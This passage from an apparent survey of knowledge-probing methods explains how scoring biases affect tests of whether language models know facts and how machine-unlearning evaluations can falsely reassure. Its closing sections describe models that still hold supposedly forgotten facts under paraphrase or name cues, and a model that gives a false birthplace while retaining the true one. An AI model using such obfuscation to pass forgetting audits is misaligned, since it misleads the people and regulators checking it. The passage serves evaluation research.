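Even with full access, probabilities are hard to compare when answers have several tokens, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, which for an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens is

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) \right)^{1/n}$$

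Averaging a name's score over its tokens can replace one bias with another. In the Volvo example, the model was 12 times as likely to write "Volvo" as "BMW Group", but averaging put "BMW Group" slightly ahead. The later tokens of a long name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so they raise the average even if the model knows nothing more about the fact.

When a tester scores a sentence with a masked model by hiding one token at a time, the visible part of a word can give away the rest. If the model splits "Togo" into two tokens, for example, it can easily predict each from the other. Wiland and colleagues therefore also hide other tokens of the same word.

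Longer answers also have more correct forms, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and the model divides its probability among them. LAMA avoided this by accepting only one recorded token. Gekhman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the recorded one. They estimate that exact matching would have recognised only 19–40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation.

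### Testing whether a model has forgotten a fact

These limits matter for machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model. For example, a person may invoke the European right to be forgotten when retraining the model without their data would cost too much. The developer then has to show that little or none of the information remains in the model. A score that is only a lower bound on what the model knows can't establish this, because a model that answers wrongly may still hold the fact.

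Some of these tests still use fill-in-the-blank prompts. In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on two models that take both images and text, using facts about 500 public figures. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by the share of the reference answer's words that it reproduced in order. Before any unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.691 on questions about the sensitive facts it was meant to forget, but only 0.170 when it filled in blanks about them. After one of the methods was applied, the scores fell to 0.391 and 0.128. A tester who saw only the 0.128 might conclude that the facts were nearly gone, although the blanks had failed to elicit most of them even before unlearning.

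Part of the difference between the question and fill-in-the-blank scores comes from scoring the question answers by word overlap. The reference answers are full sentences, such as "Stephen King's nationality is American", so a model that wrote "British" would still match about 80% of the words. The filter that Guang and colleagues used to keep only facts the model knew has the same weakness, because it also relied on word overlap. They treat the fill-in-the-blank scores as a secondary measure because these depend more on the exact form of the answer.

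A clearer case of false reassurance comes from using the same method to try to remove everything a model knew about a person. The model's score fell from 0.707 to 0.149 on questions that showed a photograph, but went from 0.748 to 0.760 on questions that gave the person's name. The model had stopped connecting the face with the facts but could still supply them when given the name.

Rewording exposes the same problem in text. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used facts that researchers had trained into the models, so it could compare the results with a model that had never learned those facts. After unlearning, some models looked adequate on the phrasings used in the process. On new paraphrases, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was on average 2.8 nats lower than if they had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Of the models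 trained to do badly on the unwanted facts, 77–87% failed the test with new paraphrases. Editing the weights directly made models forget the facts across phrasings, but it also damaged facts they were supposed to keep.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that forgetting was mostly limited to the questions used in the unlearning. Fill-in-the-blank questions showed less forgetting than true-or-false ones, so they were better at revealing what remained, but they also showed the largest losses on claims that the models should have kept. Because no single format is a safe choice, *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tests the same facts with direct questions, blanks and multiple choice.

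*GONE* (2026) adds two safeguards. It keeps only the questions and blanks the model answered correctly before unlearning, which removes blanks that already failed. It also uses only direct questions for the unlearning and saves the paraphrases and blanks for the test, so a correct answer to a paraphrase or blank suggests that the model still holds the fact.

Even with these safeguards, a wrong answer doesn't establish that the model lacks the fact. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) points out that a model can learn to give a false birthplace for the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach while retaining the true one. The usual scores for open questions count this as successful forgetting because the answer differs from the reference. The paper therefore adds yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to test whether the model still connects Wattenbach with his true birthplace.
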